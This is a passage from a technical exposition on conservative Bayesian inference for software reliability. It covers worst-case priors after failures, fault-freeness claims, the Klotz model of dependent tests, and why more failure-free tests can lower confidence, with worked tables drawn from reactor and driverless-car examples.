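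It falls because the worst case changes when the record is long enough to support a bound only slightly above the goal. Once the total passes 106 billion miles, a car exactly at the goal would be expected to have had more than eleven fatal accidents. Exactly one accident is then less likely for that car than for a car at the lower limit, so the worst case again places the probability θ at ε. As b approaches ε, the extra mileage that one accident requires, ln(b/ε)/(b − ε), approaches 1/ε, about 9.2 billion miles, whatever the values of c and θ.

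### Claims about future operation

Littlewood and Wright preferred claims about the chance that the next m tests all succeed. Salako and Muhammad found the worst-case priors for these claims when the assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and states how likely X is to lie in each.

With three intervals, from 0 to y₁, from y₁ to y₂, and from y₂ to 1, the worst case puts all of each interval's probability at a single point, as before. After any failure, that point is 0 for the first interval. Software with a failure probability of zero could not have failed, so the first interval's probability contributes nothing.

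The middle interval's share goes to one of its ends, usually y₁, for the same reason that θ went to p_l. The top interval's share goes wherever it lowers the predicted chance of success most. This is at a value much smaller than 1, where the software could plausibly have produced the test record but would still be likely to fail in future. It is not at 1 because software that always fails would have had no successes.

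To compare their results with Littlewood and Wright's, Salako and Muhammad gave each interval the probability it has under the uniform prior. The table shows the total number of tests, including failures, needed for a 99.0% chance that the next 46 tests succeed, with y₁ = 10⁻⁶ and y₂ = 10⁻⁵.

| Failures s | Uniform prior | Worst-case prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 40,440 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 62,567 | 6.8 |
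| 2 | 13,855 | 86,230 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 18,481 | 110,175 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 256,362 | 5.5 |

The ratio falls because the worst-case total starts high, but each failure still requires about five times as many extra tests as under the uniform prior. The first failure adds 22,127 tests and the ninth adds 24,533, compared with about 4,626 per failure under the uniform prior.

The formula for how many extra tests each failure requires to support a bound explains these increments. Software with a failure probability of 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ would have exactly the required chance of passing 46 tests. With that value for b and y₁ for x₁, the formula gives about 25,000 extra tests per failure, which the increments approach as failures accumulate. The value of y₂ has almost no effect on this number. In Salako and Muhammad's results for y₂ = 10⁻⁴, the ninth failure adds 24,509 tests, almost the same as for y₂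 = 10⁻⁵.

These large totals are due only partly to caution about the shape of the prior. They also arise because the interval probabilities come from the uniform prior, under which the assessor starts out 99.999% sure that the software fails more often than once in 100,000 tests.

If the assessor instead puts 75% of the probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and 25% above 10⁻⁵, the same method requires about 12,300 tests after one failure rather than 62,567. Because 12,300 is only a third more than the uniform prior requires, the table is a poor guide to what CBI would require for software that is already supported by good evidence.

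### When no amount of testing is enough

Under the uniform prior, enough successes can always offset a failure. Under CBI, they can do so only if the assessor's beliefs assign some probability to failure rates that satisfy the claim and could have produced the failure.

When the lower limit is zero, a single failure reduces confidence in a claimed bound b to zero, and further successes cannot raise it. This is because the worst-case prior puts all of θ on fault-free software, which the first failure rules out, leaving all the remaining probability beyond b.

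The same thing happens to claims about future operation if the assessor states only two intervals. The failure rules out the lower interval, whose prior probability was all at a failure probability of zero, and leaves only the upper one, which extends to certain failure. Three intervals avoid this, but only if y₁ is above zero.

Even with three intervals, a failure limits what testing can achieve. As successes accumulate, the predicted chance that the next m tests succeed approaches (1 − y₂)ᵐ but never exceeds it. If the required chance is 1 − α, the claim therefore cannot be met if y₂ is above 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ for the claim about 46 tests. An assessor who chose y₂ = 3 × 10⁻⁴ could never get above 98.6% after a failure. Without the failure, the limit would have been (1 − y₁)ᵐ, or 99.995%, because the lowest interval would still have counted.

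Arguments that software may be fault-free are especially vulnerable to failures. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, asked the assessor for only one number, the probability that the software has no faults. If this is 50% and the software has run for a year without failure, the chance that it will run for another year without failure is at least 80%, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. If the probability is 90%, the chance is above 95%. One failure reduces these lower bounds to zero, because it proves that the software has a fault and the assessor has said nothing about how often faulty software fails.

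More detailed beliefs help only if they exclude failure probabilities close to zero. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, the assessor gives a 90% probability to fault-free software, 9% to failure probabilities up to 10⁻⁶ and 0.9% to the range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. Failure-free testing raises the predicted chance of success over the next 10,000 demands towards 100%.

After one failure, the chance cannot exceed 90.5%. The failure eliminates the 90%, and in the worst case it also eliminates the 9%, because that share could lie arbitrarily close to zero. Only the 0.9% then supports the claim. If the two ranges end at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ instead, the limit is about 0.005%.

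### Failures of more than one kind

A positive lower limit may not be enough if the assessor knows what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. The claim is about the total probability of both kinds of failure.

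If the assessor states a lower limit only for this total, one failure whose kind is known permanently reduces confidence to zero, because the worst case assumes that acceptable software could fail only in the other way. For example, if the monitor misses a danger, the worst case puts the probability θ on software that sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a danger, and the observed failure rules that software out.

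With a separate lower limit for each kind of failure, confidence in the software can recover after a failure, but strict claims require many more correct decisions. In the paper's example, both limits are 10⁻¹⁵ and the goal is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a single failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor needs roughly 10 trillion more to restore 95% confidence. An assessor who ignores the kind of failure would require about a thousandth as many.

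For weaker claims, the two numbers of further tests needed to recover from a failure are close. With the values from the driving example and a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of failure, recovery takes 1.63 billion further tests instead of 1.61 billion. The difference grows as b approaches ε, because in the worst case the observed kind of failure can now be almost impossible while the total failure probability stays at the goal. The number of further tests becomes roughly ln(b/p_l)/(b − ε), which has no upper limit.

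When the records do not distinguish the two kinds of failure, counting all failures together can give too much confidence. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible split between the two kinds and using the lowest result.

The lower limit based on tyres and engines covers fatal accidents from all causes, so it does not imply that software causes any of them. If investigators trace an accident to the software, the worst case can put θ on cars whose software never causes accidents. The accident rules out that possibility, so confidence falls to zero. The figure of 1.7 billion miles therefore holds only if the cause of the accident is unknown or the assessor can justify a lower limit for that cause.

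There is some evidence for such a limit in software that learns from data. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors. They argue that results like these can support a very small positive limit if the tasks, sensors and conditions are similar enough. Such evidence makes it reasonable to rule out perfection, though it doesn't prove perfection impossible. They advise an assessor who is unwilling to rule it out to lower the limit, to zero if necessary.

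### Whether zero confidence is too cautious

It seems absurd to have no confidence in software that has failed once in a trillion tests, because software that fails most of the time could hardly have produced that record.

Salako and Muhammad call this reaction "misguided". Zero is the lowest value that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, not an estimate of the software's reliability. Terrible software is extremely unlikely to pass nearly a trillion tests, but it is the only explanation left if the only alternative is fault-free software, which could not have failed even once. The assessor may be sure that the software's reliability is somewhere in between, but has not put that belief into the prior.

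Strigini and Povyakalo expected critics to call their method fragile, and they defend the fragility as an advantage. When a product thought practically free of design faults fails, its owner normally withdraws and repairs it, shows that the failure had another cause, or shows that the fault will very rarely matter, rather than testing it further until confidence returns. Each of these responses brings new evidence and a new argument to replace the one that the failure invalidated.

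Both replies are valid but limited. Confidence is zero whether the one failure occurred in a thousand tests or a trillion, so the successes have no effect on it. An assessor who expects occasional failures should state prior beliefs that still allow some confidence after one.

An assessor who does not exclude perfection needs only a little probability in a range above zero to get almost the same result as one who sets a lower limit. In the driving example, suppose the assessor puts 89.9% of the probability below 10⁻¹², 0.1% between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁰, and the remaining 10% above 10⁻¹⁰. In the worst case, the 89.9% lies at zero, so one fatal accident eliminates it. The 0.1% lies at 10⁻¹², where an accident is still possible. By the same calculation as before, 95% confidence then requires about 1.68 billion miles, almost exactly the distance required with a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

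A belief of one in a thousand therefore has the same effect as claiming that the car cannot be better than a certain level, and it is much easier to defend. But the assessor must state this belief before the accident, because afterwards it would be easy to choose the range that gives the desired answer.

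## How dependence and runs of failures are modelled

The calculations so far treat tests as independent, so the order of the failures does not affect the results. But three failures in a row, as in the earlier record of ten tests, suggest that whatever caused the first also made the next two more likely.

Independence is much less plausible for control software that repeats the same calculation many times a second than for a reactor shutdown system. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, called the assumption "often false" for such programs and warned that it could make the results differ significantly from the program's actual behaviour.

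### Why failures come in runs

The inputs to control software, such as temperature or altitude, usually change little from one reading to the next, so successive inputs trace a path through the set of all possible inputs. If the inputs that cause failure form a cluster, a path that enters the cluster will usually stay there for several readings, and the program will fail on each one.

Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, checked whether such inputs lie close together. He examined 30 known faults in two programs that decide when to shut down a reactor, and plotted which inputs around each failure also caused failure. Every fault occupied a connected region. Bishop admitted that the application was fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones that the developers had caught, so these faults may not be typical of those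 that survive into service. He also argued that connected regions should be common because of the way programs combine calculations.

Earlier experiments on the same programs had shown how dependence between successive inputs affects the timing of failures. When each cycle received unrelated random inputs, the gaps between failures fitted a constant chance of failure. When each input moved only a small random step from its previous value, the overall proportion of failures was about the same, but the program was most likely to fail again soon after it had recovered, when its inputs were still near the faulty region.

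A failure can also corrupt data that the program uses later. Even with unrelated inputs, about half of the faults Bishop studied made the chance of another failure vary during a run of failures, because they damaged variables carried from one cycle to the next. Restarting the software may clear this damage, but it helps little if the inputs are still in a region where the program fails.

Conditions outside the program can get worse too. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an overloaded computer. If overload makes failures more likely, a failure is a sign that the computer may be overloaded and that the next test may also fail. Strigini made a similar point in a 1996 paper about operating conditions that become steadily more stressful. Salako and Zhao, who cite it, mention an aircraft flying into turbulence and a driverless car that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions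 suddenly change.

Failures can be dependent even in software that acts only on demand. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi point out in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* that similar demands tend to arrive close together. For example, an emergency in one town sends a telephone exchange a burst of similar calls.

All these causes produce positive dependence, in which one failure makes the next more likely. Negative dependence is harder to find in practice. Salako and Zhao suggest that it could arise if a tester deliberately mixed many difficult cases with easy ones, so that a success would often follow a failure on a difficult case.

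### The Klotz model

J. Klotz published a simple model of dependent trials in 1973. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) was the first paper to use it in CBI. The model has two parameters, the failure probability x and the dependence parameter λ, which is the chance that a test fails if the one before it failed. Once the outcome of the previous test is known, earlier outcomes do not affect the chance that the next test fails.

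These two numbers also determine the chance of failing after a success, which we can call q. A test fails either after a failure, with total probability xλ, or after a success, with total probability (1 − x)q. The sum must equal x, because every test has the same overall chance of failing:

x = xλ + (1 − x)q

q = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

If x is 0.001 and λ is 0.5, q is about 0.0005. Half of all failures directly follow another failure, so a test that follows a success is about half as likely to fail as the average test.

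Since q is a probability, it can't exceed 1, and this restricts λ:

max{0, (2x − 1)/x} ≤ λ ≤ 1

The restriction matters only for software that fails more than half the time, which is too unreliable to be worth testing. If x is 0.8, for example, there are too few successes to separate all the failures, so λ must be at least 0.75. If x is 0.5 or less, λ can take any value from 0 to 1.

The correlation between the outcomes of two successive tests is

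(λ − x) / (1 − x)

The correlation between successive tests is zero if λ = x, when the tests are independent, positive if λ is larger and negative if λ is smaller. Two successive tests both fail with probability xλ, compared with x² under independence. Dividing the difference, x(λ − x), by the variance of a single outcome, x(1 − x), gives the correlation, (λ − x)/(1 − x). For tests k places apart, the correlation is this value raised to the power k, so it fades quickly unless λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.5 and x = 0.001, it is below 0.001 for tests ten places apart.

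Correlation can be as high as 1, but it can't fall far below 0 when failures are rare. The lowest possible value is −x/(1 − x), or about −0.001 for software that fails once in a thousand tests. Nearly all of that software's failures would be isolated even under independence, so negative correlation can't separate them much more.

Several people have used essentially the same model. In 1996, Chen and Mills proposed a two-state chain for random testing. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi added the time that each run of the program takes, to calculate the time between failures as well as the number of tests. Outside software, Crow and Miles, in *Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions*, used Klotz's results to study errors in digital communications.

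In *A Note on the Estimation of Parameters in a Bernoulli Model*, Devore (1976) reports that Klotz could not solve the equations for the values of the model's two parameters that make the record most likely, and used an ad hoc method instead. Devore found explicit solutions by slightly changing the likelihood.

### The likelihood of a test record

To find the probability of a whole record, one multiplies the probability of the first outcome by the probability of each change, or lack of change, that follows. There are four kinds of step. Writing S for success and F for failure, the ten tests were

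S F F F S S F S S S

The first outcome is a success, which has probability 1 − x. Nine steps follow:

| Step | Probability | Number in this record |
|---|---|---|
| Success to failure | q | 2 |
| Failure to failure | λ | 2 |
| Failure to success | 1 − λ | 2 |
| Success to success | 1 − q | 3 |

The likelihood is therefore

L(x, λ) = (1 − x) q² λ² (1 − λ)² (1 − q)³

The three counts and the first and last outcomes are enough to work out the number of steps of each kind. The number of steps from failure to failure is r, the number of consecutive failures, which is 2 here. Each of the other s − r failures starts a new run, so this record has 4 − 2 = 2 runs of failures. The record begins and ends with a success, so each run has a success just before it and just after it. This gives two steps from success to failure and two from failure to success. The remaining 9 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 3 steps are from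 success to success.

For any record that begins and ends with a success, the same argument gives

L(x, λ) = (1 − x) qˢ⁻ʳ λʳ (1 − λ)ˢ⁻ʳ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻²ˢ⁺ʳ⁻¹

If the record begins with a failure, the first factor is x instead of 1 − x, and there is one fewer step from success to failure. If it ends with a failure, there is one fewer step from failure to success. Each of these changes adds one step from success to success, because the total number of steps must still be n − 1. The order has no other effect on the likelihood. For example, the record S S F S S F F F S S has the same likelihood as the original, although its single failure comes before the run of three.

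Separating the failures does change the likelihood, unless the tests are independent. The record S F S F S F S F S S also has four failures in ten tests, but r is zero. If x is 0.2 and the tests are independent, both this record and the original have a probability of about 0.00042. If x is still 0.2 but λ is 0.5, the probability of the original rises to 0.00052 and that of the separated record falls to about 0.00001. So r gives evidence about λ that the number of failures alone cannot give.

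When λ = x, q is also equal to x, and the formula becomes xˢ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ, the likelihood for independent tests.

### How runs of failures lengthen the test

Once a run of failures has started, each further test has a probability λ of continuing it. The chance that the run lasts exactly k tests is λᵏ⁻¹(1 − λ), and its average length is

1 / (1 − λ)

The gaps between runs of failures also get longer. They last 1/q tests on average, or about 1/[(1 − λ)x] when x is small. If λ is 0.9 and x is 0.001, the average run is ten failures and the average gap is 9,990 successes. The software still fails once in a thousand tests on average, but its failures come in groups of about ten.

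A series of tests can easily fit inside one of these gaps. The chance that all n tests succeed is

L(x, λ) = (1 − x)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

For a classical confidence level of 99%, this probability must be no more than 0.01 when x equals the required bound b. This requires about 4.6/[(1 − λ)b] tests, 1/(1 − λ) times as many as if the tests were independent. The table applies the exact formula to a bound of 10⁻³. The last column gives the chance that software exactly at the bound would pass the original test of 4,603 demands.

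| λ | Average run of failures | Failure-free tests needed | Chance of passing 4,603 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,599 | 1% |
| 0.001 (independent) | 1.001 | 4,603 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9,198 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 45,995 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459,956 | 95% |

The same factor appears in both places because only the first failure of a run can end a failure-free record. If failures come in runs of ten, runs start a tenth as often as failures occur, so the tester needs ten times as many tests to have the same chance of encountering one. At λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so further tests add no information. Even the strongest negative dependence would reduce the number of tests needed by only four.

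An assessor who uses CBI and knows λ must multiply the number of tests by almost the same factor. The likelihood of a failure-free record still falls as x rises, so the worst-case prior has the same two points as before. In the earlier example, with 75% prior confidence in a goal of 10⁻⁵, the number of tests needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ rises from 20,500 to about 205,000 if λ is 0.9. Assessors seldom know λ, however, and a fixed multiplier cannot reproduce all the effects of that uncertainty.

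According to Salako and Zhao, Chen and Mills had earlier found the same pattern with classical methods. Positive correlation weakened the bound that a given test record could support, but a modest correlation made little difference. The difference is small because, at λ = 0.1, the factor raises the number of tests by only about a ninth.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi also concluded that assuming independence gives optimistic results when failures cluster, but they held a different quantity fixed. They examined how clustering affects the time between failures for a given chance of failing after a success. If that chance is 10⁻⁴ and λ is 0.9, the overall failure probability is about 10⁻³, ten times what it would be if every test had a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing.

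### Whether a run counts as one failure or several

The longer test is necessary only if the claim is about x, the proportion of tests that fail. Sometimes the number of runs matters more. In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues note that a controlled system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors from its software, so they define system failure by what happens over several cycles.

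Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the choice with a spacecraft. If each failure loses one photograph, the owner needs to know the proportion of failures. If the first failure destroys the spacecraft, only the start of a run of failures matters. If the spacecraft can survive a short run but not a long one, the owner needs to know both the frequency and the length of runs. About 4,600 failure-free tests are enough to give 99% classical confidence that runs start no more than once in a thousand tests, whatever the value of λ.

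Clustering can even increase the chance of a period with no failures. Software with a failure probability of 10⁻³ has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests if they are independent, but a 90% chance if λ is 0.9. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warn that ignoring positive dependence during testing makes the estimate of x too low, while ignoring it in operation makes the predicted chance of failure-free operation too low, even if x is correct. These errors have opposite effects, so when both occur, the final prediction can be wrong in either direction.

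The usual remedy for dependence between tests is to choose a longer unit of testing. For a spacecraft's control program, the tester can treat a whole mission phase as one test, rather than each cycle, so that successive tests are independent. This removes the need for λ, but each test takes longer and there may not be time for enough of them. If the tester has to record shorter units along one continuous run, they can use only units that are far apart.

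### When the number of consecutive failures means something

The count r depends on the order of the tests as well as on the software. It is evidence about how failures will cluster in use only if the tests run in the order they would in real operation.

In *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill ran 152 test cases on Indent, a program that tidies the layout of C code, in the order its developers had arranged them. The program failed 27 times, with 11 of the failures consecutive. It failed 41% of the time after a failure but only 13% of the time after a success. A one-step model fitted the record well, but the assumption that runs were independent did not.

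They then shuffled the test cases 30 times. Each case had the same outcome wherever it came in the order, so the program was carrying nothing over from one test to the next. Statistical tests no longer found any dependence. In a random order, 27 failures in 152 tests would include four or five consecutive failures on average. The original 11 probably came from the habit of putting similar test cases next to each other, and Indent's users might produce many more or many fewer consecutive failures.

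Another of their programs, an interpreter from a large aerospace application, had 13,555 test cases. Other researchers had generated the first 10,000 at random and then added more until the tests had exercised every part of the code enough times. In one version of the program, the outcomes of the first 10,000 tests were consistent with independence. The added tests produced long runs of failures, probably because many of these tests triggered the same faults. No model with a memory of up to three tests fitted the whole sequence of outcomes.

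These were test suites rather than samples of real use, so they don't give a typical value of λ for software in service. But they show how easily a tester can create or destroy clustering. Running reactor demands in batches by type, as described earlier, could produce a large r that would not occur in operation. Shuffling the readings from a continuous drive would hide a real tendency to fail in runs. In both cases s/n still estimates the failure probability, but r is misleading.

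### What the model leaves out

In the Klotz model, the chance of failure depends only on the outcome of the previous test, but real dependence can last longer. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill also tested the C preprocessor of GCC, a widely used compiler. Its chance of failing was 22% after two successes and then a failure, 43% after a success and then two failures, and 68% after three failures. In the Klotz model, these three chances would all equal λ. Modelling this record required making the chance of failure depend on the last three outcomes, and for such a model n, s and r no longer contain all the relevant information.

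Bishop's results show that the Klotz model can greatly underestimate how long bad software may run without failing, which is a more serious problem for failure-free testing. In the model, the chance of failing after a success is always q, however many successes came before it. In one of Bishop's simulations, a fault occupied 10% of the input space and the inputs moved by at most 3% of their range per cycle. After recovering from a failure, the program ran for just over 100 cycles on average before failing again. Once it had survived 100 cycles, the expected time to the next failure was more than 1,000 further cycles, and after a long enough time it was more than 5,000. Under the Klotz model, it would have stayed at about 100.

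The dependence is also fixed for the whole record. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that this excludes software that is repaired during testing, and conditions that are harder at certain times or places, such as bad weather on particular flight routes. If the failure probability changes over time, they recommend claims about future failure-free operation instead of claims about x.

The model also treats all failures alike, so it cannot distinguish a harmless error from a dangerous one, or represent harmless errors that add up to a dangerous one. One parameter controls the clustering of both successes and failures, so an assessor who suspects that the tests came in long, easy stretches must also expect failures to come in runs.

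Salako and Zhao reply that the Klotz model is the simplest they know in which tests can be dependent, every test has the same overall chance of failing, and independence is a special case. Someone who doubts independence can use this slightly more general model to see whether the conclusion changes, and can extend the Klotz model in the same way if they doubt that too. Each more general model gives the assessor more beliefs to justify. A model in which each result depends on the previous three tests needs eight probabilities, while the Klotz model needs two.

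This is a good reason to start with the Klotz model. If the case for the software fails once one-step dependence is allowed for, the assessor learns that the case relied on independence. A case that survives the check tells the assessor less, because longer-lasting dependence of the kind Bishop found could still undermine it.

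## Why more failure-free tests can lower confidence

An assessor who doubts that tests are independent seldom knows the dependence parameter λ, but may be able to estimate how likely dependence is. Salako and Zhao therefore ask for two more prior probabilities: φ2 for positive dependence (λ above x) and φ1 for negative dependence (λ below x). The remaining probability, 1 − φ1 − φ2, is the assessor's belief in independence.

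Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) does not require the assessor to specify how strong the dependence might be, or whether it is more likely in bad software than in good. It uses whichever assumptions about these give the lowest confidence.

### Three assessors who see no failures

In their first paper on this problem, Salako and Zhao assume that the assessor can state a full prior for the failure probability, leaving only the dependence unspecified. They compare three assessors whose priors are Beta distributions with the same mean, 10⁻⁴, which is also the required bound b. The assessors differ in how confident they are that the software meets the bound. Each assigns a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. Every test then succeeds.

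At first, confidence is close to what it would be under independence. It then grows more slowly, reaches a peak and falls. Salako and Zhao prove that, as the number of tests grows, confidence tends to zero if φ2 is above zero, however small, and to certainty if φ2 is zero. The percentages after testing in this table are calculated from their theorem.

| Prior for X | Before testing | Highest confidence | After 100,000 tests | After 1,000,000 tests |
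|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 60% | 76%, near 20,000 tests | 36% | 0.8% |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 83%, near 22,000 tests | 65% | 17% |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 93%, near 30,000 tests | 93% | 91% |

Under independence, all three assessors would be more than 99.9% confident after 100,000 tests.

The proof that confidence tends to zero does not show how long this takes. The first assessor's confidence falls to 50% after about 69,000 tests, but the third assessor's would take about 10¹⁶ tests to fall that far. The third curve puts more than half of its probability on failure probabilities below 10⁻⁶, where the first curve puts almost none, and software that good can easily pass a million tests. Whether the fall matters in practice therefore depends on a part of the prior that assessors find especially hard to justify.

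### Why the successes stop helping

If a program has a failure probability just above b = 10⁻⁴ and its test outcomes are perfectly dependent (λ = 1), every outcome matches the first. The program then passes all n tests with probability of about 1 − b, or 99.99%, whether n is ten or ten million.

A much better program, with independent outcomes and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per test, has a 90% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests, a 37% chance of passing all of 100,000 and a 0.005% chance of passing all of a million. In a million tests, it would fail ten times on average.

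Early successes raise confidence because they are strong evidence against independent software that misses the bound. After 100,000 tests, that possibility is almost ruled out, and the main alternative to good software is the perfectly dependent program. Another success is certain if the program is perfectly dependent but only almost certain if the software is good, so each further success lowers confidence.

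The second paper by Salako and Zhao gives a formula for an assessor who can state only a probability θ that the software meets an engineering goal ε. If φ2 is no more than 1 − θ, the worst-case prior puts θ at ε and everything else just above b. Of the probability above b, φ2 belongs to perfectly dependent software and the rest to independent software. After n successes, confidence in the bound is

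c = θG / [θG + (1 − θ − φ2)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ2(1 − b)]

where G is the chance that software at the goal passes every test:

G = (1 − ε)[1 − ε/(1 − ε)]ⁿ⁻¹

This is almost exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ. The small difference comes from negative dependence, which makes a failure-free record very slightly less likely.

We can apply this to the earlier protection system, with θ = 0.75, ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴, for an assessor who gives positive dependence a 5% probability:

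| Failure-free tests | Independence certain | φ2 = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 84.6% |
| 20,500 | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | above 99.99% | 84.7% |
| 200,000 | above 99.99% | 67.0% |
| 500,000 | above 99.99% | 9.2% |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.99% | 0.07% |

The 20,500 tests that gave 95% confidence under independence now give 89%, and no number of tests gives 95%. After about 161,000 successes, confidence is back at the 75% the assessor started with.

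The position of the peak follows from the formula by a short calculation, which Salako and Zhao do not give. For small ε and b, the odds against the claim are very nearly

[(1 − θ − φ2)e^(−(b − ε)n) + φ2e^(εn)] / θ

The first term shrinks as the tests eliminate independent bad software, and the second grows as good software becomes less likely to have passed them all. The odds against the claim are lowest when the two changes cancel:

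(b − ε)(1 − θ − φ2)e^(−(b − ε)n) = εφ2e^(εn)

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1/b) ln[(1 − θ − φ2)(b − ε) / (εφ2)]

With the values above, the expression in square brackets is 36. Its natural logarithm is 3.58, so the peak comes at about 35,800 tests.

A stricter goal delays the fall but raises the peak only a little. With ε = 10⁻⁶, confidence peaks at 93.3% after about 60,000 tests and is still 85% after a million. Increasing prior confidence in the goal from θ = 0.75 to 0.9, with φ2 still at 0.05, also raises the peak only a little, to 92.9%.

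### Software that may be fault-free

If the engineering goal is perfection, ε is zero and G is 1. Fault-free software passes any number of tests, so successes never count against it. Confidence then rises towards

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ2]

and stops there. For an assessor who is 70% sure that a reactor protection system has no faults, as in Salako and Zhao's example, and who gives positive dependence a 5% probability, this limit is 93.3%. Further successes cannot separate the two remaining explanations, fault-free software and perfectly dependent software that happened to pass.

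Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, prove the related result that a failure-free test can't lower the probability that software is fault-free. Fault-free software always passes, so its probability after the test is its prior probability divided by the overall chance of passing, which is at most 1.

The limit is lower if the assessor gives perfection only part of the probability θ. Suppose the assessor assigns 40% probability to fault-free software and another 35% to failure probabilities up to 10⁻⁵. With φ2 = 0.05, confidence settles at 0.40/0.45, or about 89%, because the contribution of the 35% falls to zero in the worst case.

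A belief in perfection therefore helps while the software keeps passing, although a single failure rules perfection out. The assessor must still deal with dependence. Even if ε is zero, an assessor with θ = 0.75 needs φ2 to be below about 0.04 to reach 95% confidence, and below about 0.0076 to reach 99%.

### How much doubt about independence is too much

These are calculations from the same formula for θ = 0.75, ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴:

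| φ2 | Tests to reach 95% | Highest confidence | Tests at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,500 | approaches 100% | no peak |
| 0.001 | 20,800 | 99.7% | 77,100 |
| 0.01 | 24,400 | 97.5% | 53,800 |
| 0.02 | 33,200 | 95.5% | 46,400 |
| 0.05 | never | 90.4% | 35,800 |
| 0.1 | never | 83.9% | 26,000 |
| 0.2 | never | 75.7% | 8,100 |

With a doubt of one in a thousand, the claim needs only about 300 tests more than the original 20,500, so assuming independence does little harm. With a doubt of one in a hundred, it needs about a fifth more tests, and above roughly 2.3%, testing cannot support the claim. If φ2 is above 0.225, confidence falls from the first test. Salako and Zhao call testing futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system, and advise getting stronger evidence before testing.

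They also calculated the strictest bound that an assessor could claim with 99% confidence after 100,000 failure-free tests. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ under independence, but Salako and Zhao report a bound of 0.1 when φ2 is 0.0035. That would allow the software to fail one time in ten. (Their results under independence imply that θ is about 0.7, and with that value their formula gives a bound nearer 0.26. Either is useless for a safety system.)

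The change is so large because the bound rises slowly at first and then jumps. With θ = 0.7, it rises only from 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ as φ2 goes from zero to 0.0025. Above about 0.0026, perfectly dependent software alone makes up more than 1% of the posterior. Raising b slightly no longer helps, because such software passes with probability 1 − b, which stays close to 1 until b is large. If the software might be fault-free, the same doubt of 0.0035 raises the bound only to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ under independence.

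The probability of negative dependence, φ1, has almost no effect in any of these cases, because even the strongest negative dependence barely changes the chance of a failure-free record when failures are rare. At ε = 10⁻⁵, it reduces that chance by only about one part in 10,000 over a million tests. Salako and Zhao add that a long run of successes is evidence against negative dependence.

Doubting that tests are independent can even raise confidence at first. In an appendix, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who thinks an independent, failure-free series of tests is as unlikely as the other stated beliefs allow. This assessor is more confident at first than someone who assumes independence, and less confident only later. This happens because the assessor expects the software to be poor if its tests are independent, and the first few successes rule out that possibility.

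### Should good results ever count against a system?

A natural objection is that a successful test can't be evidence against the software. Each time, the software did what it was supposed to do, so a method that lowers confidence after a million successes seems flawed.

A success supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. For any single prior, confidence before a test equals the average of the confidence after a success and the confidence after a failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a failure would raise confidence, a success must therefore lower it. This is the case after 100,000 successes under the prior above, because a failure would prove that the program was not perfectly dependent. A perfectly dependent program that has passed one test can never fail, whereas software at the engineering goal fails occasionally.

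The same thing happens outside software. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine testing whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy with a laboratory test that is wrong 30% of the time. A positive result indicates Britain, but one pot in a hundred comes from a maker whose methods produce a positive result 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Five positive results in a row make a British origin about 95% likely. More positive results reduce this, eventually to the 50% the investigators began with, because an ordinary British pot would have produced a few negatives by then.

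They find a similar effect in the standard test of whether a large number is prime, which cryptographic programs repeat until the chance of error seems negligible. If a memory error has changed the program so that it accepts every number, repeating the test adds no evidence that a number is prime. They estimate the chance of such an error at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that has been in memory for a month, and repetition cannot reduce the risk of a wrong answer below that. This minimum risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk calculated from the mathematics of the test alone.

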